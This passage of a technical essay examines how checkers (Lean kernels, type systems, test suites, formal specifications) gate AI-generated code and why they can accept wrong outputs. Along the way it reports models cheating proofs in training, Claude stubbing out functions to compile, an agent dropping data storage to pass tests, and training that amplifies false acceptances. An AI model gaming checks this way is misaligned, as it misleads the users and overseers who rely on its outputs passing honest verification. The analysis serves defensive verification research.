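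Max argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean proofs are an obvious thing to reward. Max also says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it found or came across some when a model cheated in training.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, expects more bugs and expects models to exploit them, but thinks experts would notice. An exploit stays hidden only if every method of inspection misses it. The faulty declaration in the Collatz proof, for example, causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He worries more about a small exploit inside a very large proof.

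Thomas's argument depends on people examining the proof after the kernel accepts it. A generate-and-check loop releases the proof immediately, so the loop lacks this protection unless its designer requires those inspections before release.

Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to. The apparent examples were publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is useful evidence about current models, but the safety proof cannot rely on it because the proof has to hold for any model.

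## Type checkers as the checker

Lean's kernel is a type checker, and most programmers use a simpler one every time they compile a program. An ordinary type specifies much less than a theorem does. For example, it might specify only that a function takes a whole number and returns one. Releasing only code that type-checks takes little compute and works for any task, but it enforces a weak specification.

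### Progress and preservation

The rules of a programming language define which steps a program can take, such as reducing 2 + 3 to 5. If no rule covers true + 3, a program that reaches it is stuck, meaning it has not finished but has no next step.

A type system is sound if a well-typed program never gets stuck. Most proofs of soundness use a method from Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, which now usually takes the form of two lemmas:

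- Progress: a well-typed program has either finished or can take a step.
- Preservation: if a well-typed program takes a step, the result is well typed and has the same type.

The expression "if 2 < 3 then 4 + 1 else 0" has type Int (a whole number). It becomes "if true then 4 + 1 else 0", then "4 + 1", then "5". Preservation guarantees that each of these has type Int, and progress guarantees that none of them is stuck. "The program has type Int" is an invariant, like x = r + y·q in the division program.

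Neither lemma implies that the steps ever run out. In lecture slides, Tatlock (2016) states the resulting theorem as a choice between two outcomes: a program that type-checks either runs forever or reaches a value. Both of these functions, written in the language Scala, have the right types:

```
def twice(n: Int): Int  = twice(n)
def square(n: Int): Int = n + n
```

The first calls itself forever. The second returns 6 for square(3), where the right answer is 9. Type soundness is therefore a safety property. It amounts to partial correctness with a very weak postcondition, since it guarantees only that if the function returns anything, it returns an Int. A well-typed program can also crash in ways the language defines, such as by raising an exception when it divides by zero.

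### Type systems with deliberate gaps

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its type system is unsound on purpose. The documentation page TypeScript's *Soundness* gives this example:

```
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
```

The compiler now treats usersAge as a number, but the variable holds the text "23", so adding 1 produces "231". By default, the compiler also lets a program handle mouse events with a function that expects keyboard events, although a stricter setting reports this as an error.

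TypeScript's designers accepted such gaps in soundness because they wanted to support all existing JavaScript code and add no type checks to the running program. *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues, 2014) presented an experimental "Safe" compiler mode that closed the gaps with stricter rules at compile time and some extra checks at run time.

If the type checker for a sound language accepts a program, no run of that program will get stuck, whereas acceptance by the TypeScript compiler means only that the program follows the compiler's rules. A gate that runs the TypeScript compiler is therefore sound for the specification "this program compiles", but not for "every variable holds a value of its declared type".

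### Closing the escape hatches

Languages with sound type systems usually have escape hatches too, such as casts that override a value's type and Rust's unsafe blocks. In *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024), Timany, Krebbers and colleagues call the usual soundness result "a rather weak theorem" because it covers only programs that are entirely well typed, so it doesn't apply to a program with even one unsafe part.

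Human programmers can use a type system's escape hatches sparingly and review them carefully, but an arbitrary model may put its whole program inside one. The checker therefore has to reject any program that uses them.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act by submitting Scala programs. Its system, TACIT, compiles each program in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts, runtime reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs) and annotations that switch checks off. Safe mode also forbids calls to unsafe global library functions, since a program could otherwise use a cast hidden inside a library. If a library module uses unsafe features internally in ways that should have no visible effect, its programmers can mark it as "assumed safe", which adds it to the trusted base.

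Once the escape hatches are closed, types can express more useful rules than "returns an Int". In TACIT, a program can open a file or a network connection only through a value called a capability, and each function's type records which capabilities it uses. Secret files are wrapped, and the agent can apply a function to their contents only if the function uses no capabilities. The agent can therefore count the words in a secret document, but the compiler rejects any program that tries to send the document somewhere.

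Odersky and colleagues tried to make two models leak secrets, with 131 trials for each. With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The guarantee doesn't cover timing, so an agent could still reveal one bit of a secret by changing how long its program runs. It also doesn't cover other programs the agent launches, which run outside Scala. For those, safety depends on a list of permitted commands.

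A type check, unlike a test, does not require running the candidate. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prevent half-finished actions. In the paper's example, an agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as an Int. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and a second that returns a sentence. The second line has the wrong type, so the compiler rejects both and the balance stays at 100. If the system had found the error only while running the code, it would already have subtracted the 50.

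The evidence on how type checking affects task success is mixed. On a customer-service benchmark, Odersky and colleagues found that three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On the same family of tasks, the better model in Zhao and colleagues' study solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% without it, though they describe the result as on par with ordinary tool calls. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's code. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop with LACUNA comes from the type checking itself.

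### Checking types while the model writes

A generate-and-check loop checks a program only once it is complete. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) check after every token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step). An ordinary type checker rejects every unfinished program, so they needed a way to tell whether an unfinished program could still become a well-typed one.

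Their method works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random.
2. An automaton, a program that reads the text one character at a time, tests whether some well-typed program begins with the text so far plus this token.
3. If so, the software adds the token. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws again, which needs no further call to the model.
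4. The software accepts the token that ends the text only if the program is already complete and well typed.

The automaton tracks which variables exist, their types, and which part of the program it is reading. It has what Mündler and colleagues call the prefix property, which means that from every state it can reach, some further text leads to a complete, well-typed program.

In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B is writing a function that tests whether a text represents a whole number. It has got this far:

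```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

| Possible next text | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Reject | No variable has the name "number" |
| `()` | Reject | num is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | Reject | parseInt needs text, and num is a number |
| `.toString()` | Accept | This turns the number into text |

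Without the constraint, CodeLlama chose the fourth option and the program did not compile. To find the fifth, the automaton searches a graph of types. A number has a member called toString, which is a function that returns text. The search could continue forever through more and more complicated types, so the software stops it early. As a result, it sometimes blocks a valid token, but it is designed never to let the model write a partial program that cannot be completed into a well-typed one.

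Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. When the models generated code without constraints, about 94% of the compilation errors were type errors, so checking only the syntax would have helped little.

| Measure | Unconstrained | With type constraints |
|---|---|---|
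| Failed to compile, HumanEval, all six models | 292 | 94 |
| Failed to compile, MBPP, all six models | 248 | 117 |
| Passed the tests, HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Passed the tests, HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Repaired a broken program, HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 20.9% |

Compilation errors fell by more than half, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average in relative terms. Most programs already compiled without the constraints, and a well-typed program can still compute the wrong thing. The gains were larger for translating Python functions into TypeScript (5.0%) and for repairing programs that had failed to compile (37.0%). Generation took roughly 40% to 50% longer.

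Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built a similar system for a typed version of Lua, aimed at video games and robots. The "correctness" in their title means that a program obeys the language's rules and uses a given set of functions properly, not that it does what the user wanted.

### When the constraints make programs worse

The figures from Mündler and colleagues depend on using the constraints only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without them. They did this because their automaton handles only part of TypeScript. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six models with the constraints on for every program. On HumanEval, at the least random setting, all six solved fewer problems with the constraints than without them. Qwen2.5 32B fell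 from 82.3% to 72.3%.

The cause was incompleteness. The automaton would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled. Many programs call a helper function before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the automaton does not. In one case, a model had written "is", the start of a call to isPalindrome, which it would have defined later. The automaton blocked that name, so the model wrote isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program type-checked but gave wrong answers.

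An incomplete checker rejects some good programs. If it runs during generation rather than at the end, it also changes what the model writes next, and can push the model into text it would almost never have produced otherwise. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A rule that forbade the optional space before an equals sign cut the exact-match score of Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, from 62.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. With a grammar that allowed everything TOML allows, constraints raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 31.3% to 48.1%.

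*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) raises a related objection, that constrained decoding excludes ill-typed programs but may worsen the choice among well-typed ones. The two TypeScript experiments are compatible, though, and suggest letting the model write freely first and adding constraints only if the result fails to compile. The finished program should still go through the real compiler, because 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid, even excluding the attempts that hit a limit.

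### Why generation may never end

The prefix property guarantees that some sequence of tokens would complete the partial program so that it type-checks, which is the angelic reading of choice again. It doesn't guarantee that the model will generate such a sequence, and an arbitrary model could keep adding tokens forever without finishing the program.

Real models sometimes do this. CodeLlama 34B once tried to sort a number, which is a type error. The automaton steered it to toString instead, and the model then kept slicing, reversing and joining text until it hit the limit. The automaton didn't intervene because the program could still have ended properly after every token. Mündler and colleagues attribute the remaining compilation errors to loops like this one. In the later experiment, Gemma 2 2B hit the time or token limit in about 6% of its constrained attempts on HumanEval, compared with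 0.1% of its unconstrained ones.

Software could guarantee a well-typed program for every task by completing unfinished programs itself. For example, it could end any function that must return a number with "return 0", which type-checks. This guarantee is possible only because the specification is so weak that a useless program satisfies it.

### A type-safety theorem for agents

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) applies progress and preservation to agents themselves instead of the code they write. The λ_A language extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made of functions. Its additions include model calls that take and return a string, tool calls, loops that run for at most n rounds, and guards. A guard runs part of an agent and passes the result through if it meets a condition; otherwise, the agent is stuck.

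Liu proves that a well-typed agent either produces a value of the right type or gets stuck at a failed guard. The progress lemma shows that it can't get stuck at any other construct. Liu assumes that model and tool calls always return something. A loop can either start another round or stop because it has none left, and a branch that depends on a classification must have a case for every possible label. Liu checked the proofs with Coq (now called Rocq).

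A guard is a gate that allows one attempt, and a failed guard counts as an abstention. The theorem therefore rules out any other kind of agent failure if its assumptions hold. They often don't, because real model services time out and limit how many requests a user can make, as Liu acknowledges. The theorem also covers only models that always give the same reply to the same input.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens when a loop runs out of rounds. In the overview, the agent gets stuck, but under the formal rule, the loop returns its current string. The theorem holds only under the formal rule, because otherwise an agent could get stuck by running out of rounds as well as by failing a guard. Under that rule, an agent that runs out of rounds halfway through a task returns its unfinished work as the result. The type system accepts this because finished and unfinished answers are both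 strings. To prevent unfinished work from being returned, the designer has to put a guard after the loop whose condition can recognise a finished answer.

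## Test suites as the checker

For most software, nobody has a condition that recognises every finished answer, so programmers run the code on examples and compare the results with the expected ones. Coding agents do the same in a generate-and-check loop, with a test suite as the checker. They write a change, run the tests, and try again if any fail.

### What passing the tests proves

One task in HumanEval asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show this answer from an early code model:

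```
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to int cuts off decimals, so 2.5 becomes 2. The benchmark's original tests use only whole numbers, so the function passes them.

A checker that runs a fixed set of tests is sound for the specification "x passes these tests". The six-line proof works for that specification, so the loop never releases a program that failed a test. But the checker isn't sound for "x is correct", because line 5 of the proof would be false. Adding tests can't fix this for a function with infinitely many possible inputs, because a program can always store the right answers for the tested inputs and return wrong answers for the rest. An arbitrary model could submit such a program on its first call.

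Even the weaker guarantee relies on the software that runs the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of whether patches that pass tests are correct. In one early set-up for repairing the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. A program may also pass a timing-dependent test once and fail it on the next run.

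### The success formula

No finite suite can guarantee correctness against an arbitrary model, so any estimate of how often accepted programs are right needs an assumption about the model. Suppose that attempts at a task are independent and each is right with probability p. The tests accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Following Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, let

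a = τp, the probability that an attempt is right and passes, and

s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that an attempt passes.

The loop releases a right answer on try k if the tests reject the first k − 1 attempts and the next one is right and passes. This has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding these probabilities for the first N tries gives a geometric series:

a[1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹] = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

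Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that generates N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ is the probability that the loop releases anything. The factor a/s is its precision, the probability that a released answer is right. Only the first factor contains N, so retries raise completion but leave precision unchanged. However many tries the loop makes, the probability of success can't exceed a/s. (With a sound checker, f = 0 and this ceiling is 1.)

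Suppose the tests accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, so τ = 1 and f = 0.05.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Tries allowed | No release | Right answer released | Wrong answer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 85.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 20.9% | 54.6% | 24.6% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.0% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 94.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 54.1% | 7.7% | 38.1% |
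| 1% | 100 | 0.2% | 16.8% | 83.0% |

The ceiling is 0.69 for p = 0.1 and 0.17 for p = 0.01. On the harder task, where p = 0.01, a hundred tries almost always produce an answer, but that answer is wrong about five times out of six.

Odds make the reason clearer. Among accepted answers, the ratio of right to wrong is

(p / (1 − p)) × (τ / f).

Passing the tests here multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by 20. If the model is right once in a hundred attempts, those odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so only about 17% of accepted answers are right. For 99% of accepted answers to be right on this task, the tests could let through only about one in 9,800 wrong answers.

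### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Precision is the same on every try for a single task, but across many tasks it falls on later tries, because the loop finishes the easy tasks early and the hard ones remain.

Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time and the others 13% of the time. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

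With these values, an answer that passes on the first try is right 84% of the time. If the tests reject the first attempt, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. An answer that passes on the second try is therefore right only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third try only 42% of the time. It would be useful for a system to tell its user how many attempts it needed.

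This also affects when to stop. For one task with a known p, every try has the same expected value, so the loop should either continue indefinitely or never start. When the difficulty is unknown, each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so it can be best to stop after a few. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit was at most five tries for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. When wrong answers were harmful enough, the best limit was zero.

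### The first measurements

Stroebl and colleagues measured false acceptance by using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and much larger test suites as a stand-in for the truth. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong answers among those accepted. For some of them, accepted answers were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. These models are now very old, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any imperfect tests.

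Iyengar reports that on HumanEval the false acceptance rate f, the share of wrong answers that pass the tests, rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The earlier result went the other way because it measured the share of passing answers that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass, but it makes so few that its accepted answers are still more reliable. A designer who changes the model therefore has to measure f again, because it isn't a fixed property of the test suite.

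The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe a study of two earlier program-repair systems in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the systems searched a larger set of candidate patches, they found fewer correct repairs, because they often accepted a wrong patch first.

### One accepted patch in five

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on its patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected the 11,041 patches with which the top 30 agents had passed by the end of 2025. They then strengthened the tests:

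1. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for each issue, aimed at code that the reference fix affects.
2. It wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the original tests.
3. If a wrong patch also passed the extra tests, it wrote another test to reject that patch.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

One issue asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be in an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used the password "secret". But a password could also be a whole number, and 25 patches that passed the test would fail on such a password because they never converted it to text.

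Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Most of the patches were therefore reasonable attempts that were wrong outside the tested cases.

The new tests were also faulty for 53 of the 500 issues, because they required details of the reference fix that a correct patch didn't need. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding those issues gives 1,683 rejections, or 15%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the corrections. The stronger suites are also finite and may still accept some wrong patches.

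Running more of the code helped less than I expected. Tests aimed at lines that no earlier test had reached raised the number of issues with at least one rejected patch from 190 to 198. Tests aimed at the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored only 45.9%, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

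### Tests that agents write

A benchmark comes with tests, but a new request from a user often doesn't, so the agent writes its own. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. The researchers gathered 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages and used the official tests to label each patch right or wrong. Twelve agents then wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran those tests on the patches.

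The last column of the table counts a task only if the agent's tests failed on the original faulty code, passed on the reference fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
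| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but they rejected or failed to judge half of the right ones. This lowers τ, which reduces both precision and completion. If half of all candidates are right, and every wrong patch that the tests didn't reject counts as accepted, then at the average rates about 81% of the patches accepted by GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be right, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter tests would also require more tries.

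An agent's tests can be too loose and too strict at once. One task concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default_bind setting contained several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not, so Sol's tests accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue does not mention address order or an empty setting.

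The Caddy example also shows a weakness in the benchmark, since a patch can count as wrong for breaking a rule that the issue never states. Lu and colleagues tried to remove tasks with poor official tests, but some disagreements between the tests and the issue remain. They also removed tasks whose faults most agents could easily reproduce, so the figures are probably worse than they would be for everyday work. Even so, these tests are far from sound. For more than half of the tasks, every agent in the table failed to reject at least one wrong patch.

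### Training against the tests

So far we have treated f as fixed for each model. Training can change it, because developers often reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when the check accepts some wrong answers. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so training makes both more likely, and the question is which grows faster.

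Divide the model's answers into right ones (G), false acceptances (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the check accepts every right answer. Let v_G be the direction in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of a right answer, with the length of v_G giving the rate. Define v_H and v_N in the same way. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q grows exactly when

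(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour false acceptances over right answers. It can be negative, which holds false acceptances back. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so false acceptances can reinforce themselves.

In the simplest case, the model has one possible answer of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so q, the share of false acceptances, grows if it is already above one half. In a neural network, the answers depend on common parameters, and q can grow even when it starts below one half. In one of the paper's simulations, q started at 30% and rose, while the number of right answers first increased and then fell. In a run where q started at 10%, the number of right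 answers kept increasing.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately set up the flaw and taught the model to exploit it beforehand, so the result shows that a gap this large is possible but not that it is typical.

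The training record alone can't show this. It contains the answers and the check's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Someone has to find out whether the accepted answers are correct. When the researchers did this for a quarter of them and used the results to correct the training, the model answered 95.2% of test prompts correctly.

A model trained this way may get many more wrong answers past similar tests, so its developers can't rely on a value of f that they measured before training.

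### Random inputs and hidden tests

A stored table of answers works only if the program's author can predict the tests. Property-based testing makes the tests much harder to predict. The tester states a property that should hold for every input, and software checks it on many randomly generated inputs. For get_positive, the property could be that the output contains exactly the positive elements of the input, unchanged and in the same order. A random list with decimals would expose the faulty version.

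If the software draws fresh test inputs after the model has submitted its program, we can limit the chance that a faulty program passes, whatever model wrote it. Suppose a program gives wrong results on at least a fraction ε of the inputs that the generator produces. The chance that it passes n independent tests is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 2,000, this is about two in a billion. Even if the loop makes a thousand attempts, the chance that it releases such a program is below one in 500,000.

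This guarantee is much stronger than "passes these tests", but it still permits rare errors. A program that misbehaves on one input in a million passes 2,000 random tests 99.8% of the time, and an attacker who knows the bad input can trigger the error every time. The calculation also assumes that the property captures what the user wants, and that the program can't distinguish a test from ordinary use.

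Hidden tests keep the model from fitting its program to particular examples. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests influenced the choice of a patch and which the evaluators withheld until the choice was final. If the loop retries whenever the hidden tests fail, they become part of the gate, and the success formula applies to the combined suite. Running them once at the end and abstaining if they fail avoids this. That single run also gives a fair estimate of how often the visible tests accept wrong programs, though it counts only errors the hidden tests can detect.

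Hiding tests from agents doesn't make the tests more thorough. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, and about a fifth of the patches that passed them were still wrong.

### The Bun port

In some projects, existing tests have worked very well as a gate. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

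Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. On Linux the suite had about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six supported platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. Two further copies of Claude also reviewed each change, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of memory error, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked unsafe.

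The compiler alone would have been a poor checker. When Sumner told Claude to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that had the right types but did nothing.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- One line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so there the program stopped adding the file. Debug builds still worked.
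- Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- A change in how Bun handles colour codes made it print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

If the specification was "behaves like the old version", the tests accepted a program that didn't satisfy it. The port was still a success by ordinary standards. Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version fixes, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June. In July, Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account.

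The success formula suggests two reasons why this worked better than fixing unfamiliar issues. Claude had the old program to copy, so each piece of the translation had a good chance of being right. A serious mistake was likely to break at least one of more than a million checks. A new feature with a one-paragraph description and a handful of tests has neither advantage.

Sumner also didn't consider passing the tests sufficient for release. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review. It also expanded its use of fuzzing, a relative of property-based testing that feeds a program generated inputs to look for failures. The team already fuzzed other parts of Bun, and it now added continuous fuzzing of the parsers, which read code and data files. By July the new fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

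## What an accepted output may still get wrong

The 19 faults in the Bun port got past the tests because a test suite checks only some inputs. But even when a checker is both sound and complete, acceptance guarantees only what is true of every output that satisfies the specification.

Let S be the set of outputs that satisfy the specification, and let h(y) be the harm that output y would do. When the system releases an output, the user knows only that its harm is at most the largest value of h on S. No smaller bound holds, because an arbitrary model may return the most harmful output in S. Adding a requirement never enlarges S, so it can't make the worst accepted output more harmful.

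### Sorting with a condition missing

The sorting checker that accepted an empty list lacked one obvious condition. A missing condition is harder to notice in a longer specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* discusses a task called sort_third, in which a program must sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. The specification has three conditions, and for the input [9, 5, 8, 1, 7, 2, 4], only the output [1, 5, 8, 4, 7, 2, 9] satisfies all three. If any one of them is missing, a simple wrong program passes.

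| Missing condition | Wrong output that passes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the same elements as the input | [0, 5, 8, 0, 7, 2, 0] | Writes 0 in every third position |
| The other positions do not change | [1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9] | Sorts the whole list |
| Every third position is in order | [9, 5, 8, 1, 7, 2, 4] | Nothing |

In the same paper, six models wrote specifications for all 164 HumanEval tasks. A model then tried to prove in Rocq that each specification allowed about 756 correct input-output pairs, and the researchers also looked for proofs that it allowed any of 10 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications did best, passing on 28.05% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.1's passed on 1.22%. These figures understate the specifications' quality because the proofs were hard to find. Even with expert-written specifications, the best model could prove all the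 correct pairs for only 30.49% of tasks.

All three conditions for sort_third concern the input and the output, so none of them limits the running time. The usual specification for sorting, that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, doesn't limit it either. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it reaches the sorted one meets this specification and always terminates, so it is totally correct. But a list of 20 different elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings per second the program could take 77 years.

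Coding agents do find gaps like these. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests even though it was useless.

### Accepted programs that never return

If the specification requires only partial correctness, the worst accepted program never returns anything. Hoare's rules can prove such a program partially correct for any precondition and any postcondition.

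| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {P and true} skip {P} | "skip" changes nothing |
| 2 | {P} while true do skip {P and not true} | Iteration, from line 1 |
| 3 | {P} while true do skip {Q} | "P and not true" is false, and false implies Q |

So if Q is "the output is the sorted input", a perfect checker for partial correctness accepts this infinite loop as a sorting program. The generate-and-check loop around the model finishes, since it has released an accepted output, but the released program runs forever.

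Verification languages now prevent this by requiring a proof of termination unless the programmer opts out.

- **Dafny** requires every loop and recursive call to have a quantity that decreases and cannot decrease forever. It often guesses the quantity, and otherwise the programmer states it in a "decreases" clause. Nothing decreases in "while true do skip", so Dafny rejects the loop. Writing `decreases *` permits it to run forever.
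- **Verus**, a verifier for programs in Rust, also asks for a decreases clause by default. An attribute turns off this requirement for code that will run, but not for functions that proofs use.
- **Lean** accepts an ordinary recursive function only with evidence that it terminates. If the programmer marks a function `partial`, it can run forever, but proofs cannot use its definition, so nobody can prove what it returns. A newer option, `partial_fixpoint`, allows proofs of partial correctness for some functions that may not terminate.

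A gate meant to enforce total correctness has to reject candidates that use these opt-outs, just as TACIT rejects unchecked casts. It also has to reject Dafny's `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` markers, which skip proof obligations. Even then, the sorting program that needs 77 years would pass, because a termination proof doesn't limit how long the program runs.

### Specifications that exclude nothing

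Hardware engineers have long dealt with *vacuous* properties, which hold for a trivial reason. For example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is true of a circuit that never receives a request. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* quotes IBM researchers who reported that typically 20% of the formulas in their first verification runs were trivially valid, and that each case pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial hardware verification tools now routinely test for vacuity, but the software around AI agents has no equivalent test.

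An impossible precondition also makes a specification vacuous, since {false} C {Q} is true for every program C. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that passed a check which translated it back into English and compared the result with the original. A review of the proof then showed that two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed.

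The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses are contradictory. The test can miss a contradiction when the proof uses an argument that needs the real conclusion.

Vacuity becomes a much bigger problem when the model writes the specification as well as the program. An arbitrary model can write the specification "true" and prove that its program satisfies it. If the gate accepts any program with a valid proof of some specification, it accepts every program.

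In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much verification proves about a program. They reproduced a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula proposed in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each problem in HumanEval and in two collections of harder programming problems. The last two columns of the table give percentages of the programs that Dafny accepted.

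| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | With a postcondition that refers to the specification file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny proved that they terminate and are well formed, but not that their answers are right. This probably happened because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. It had only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

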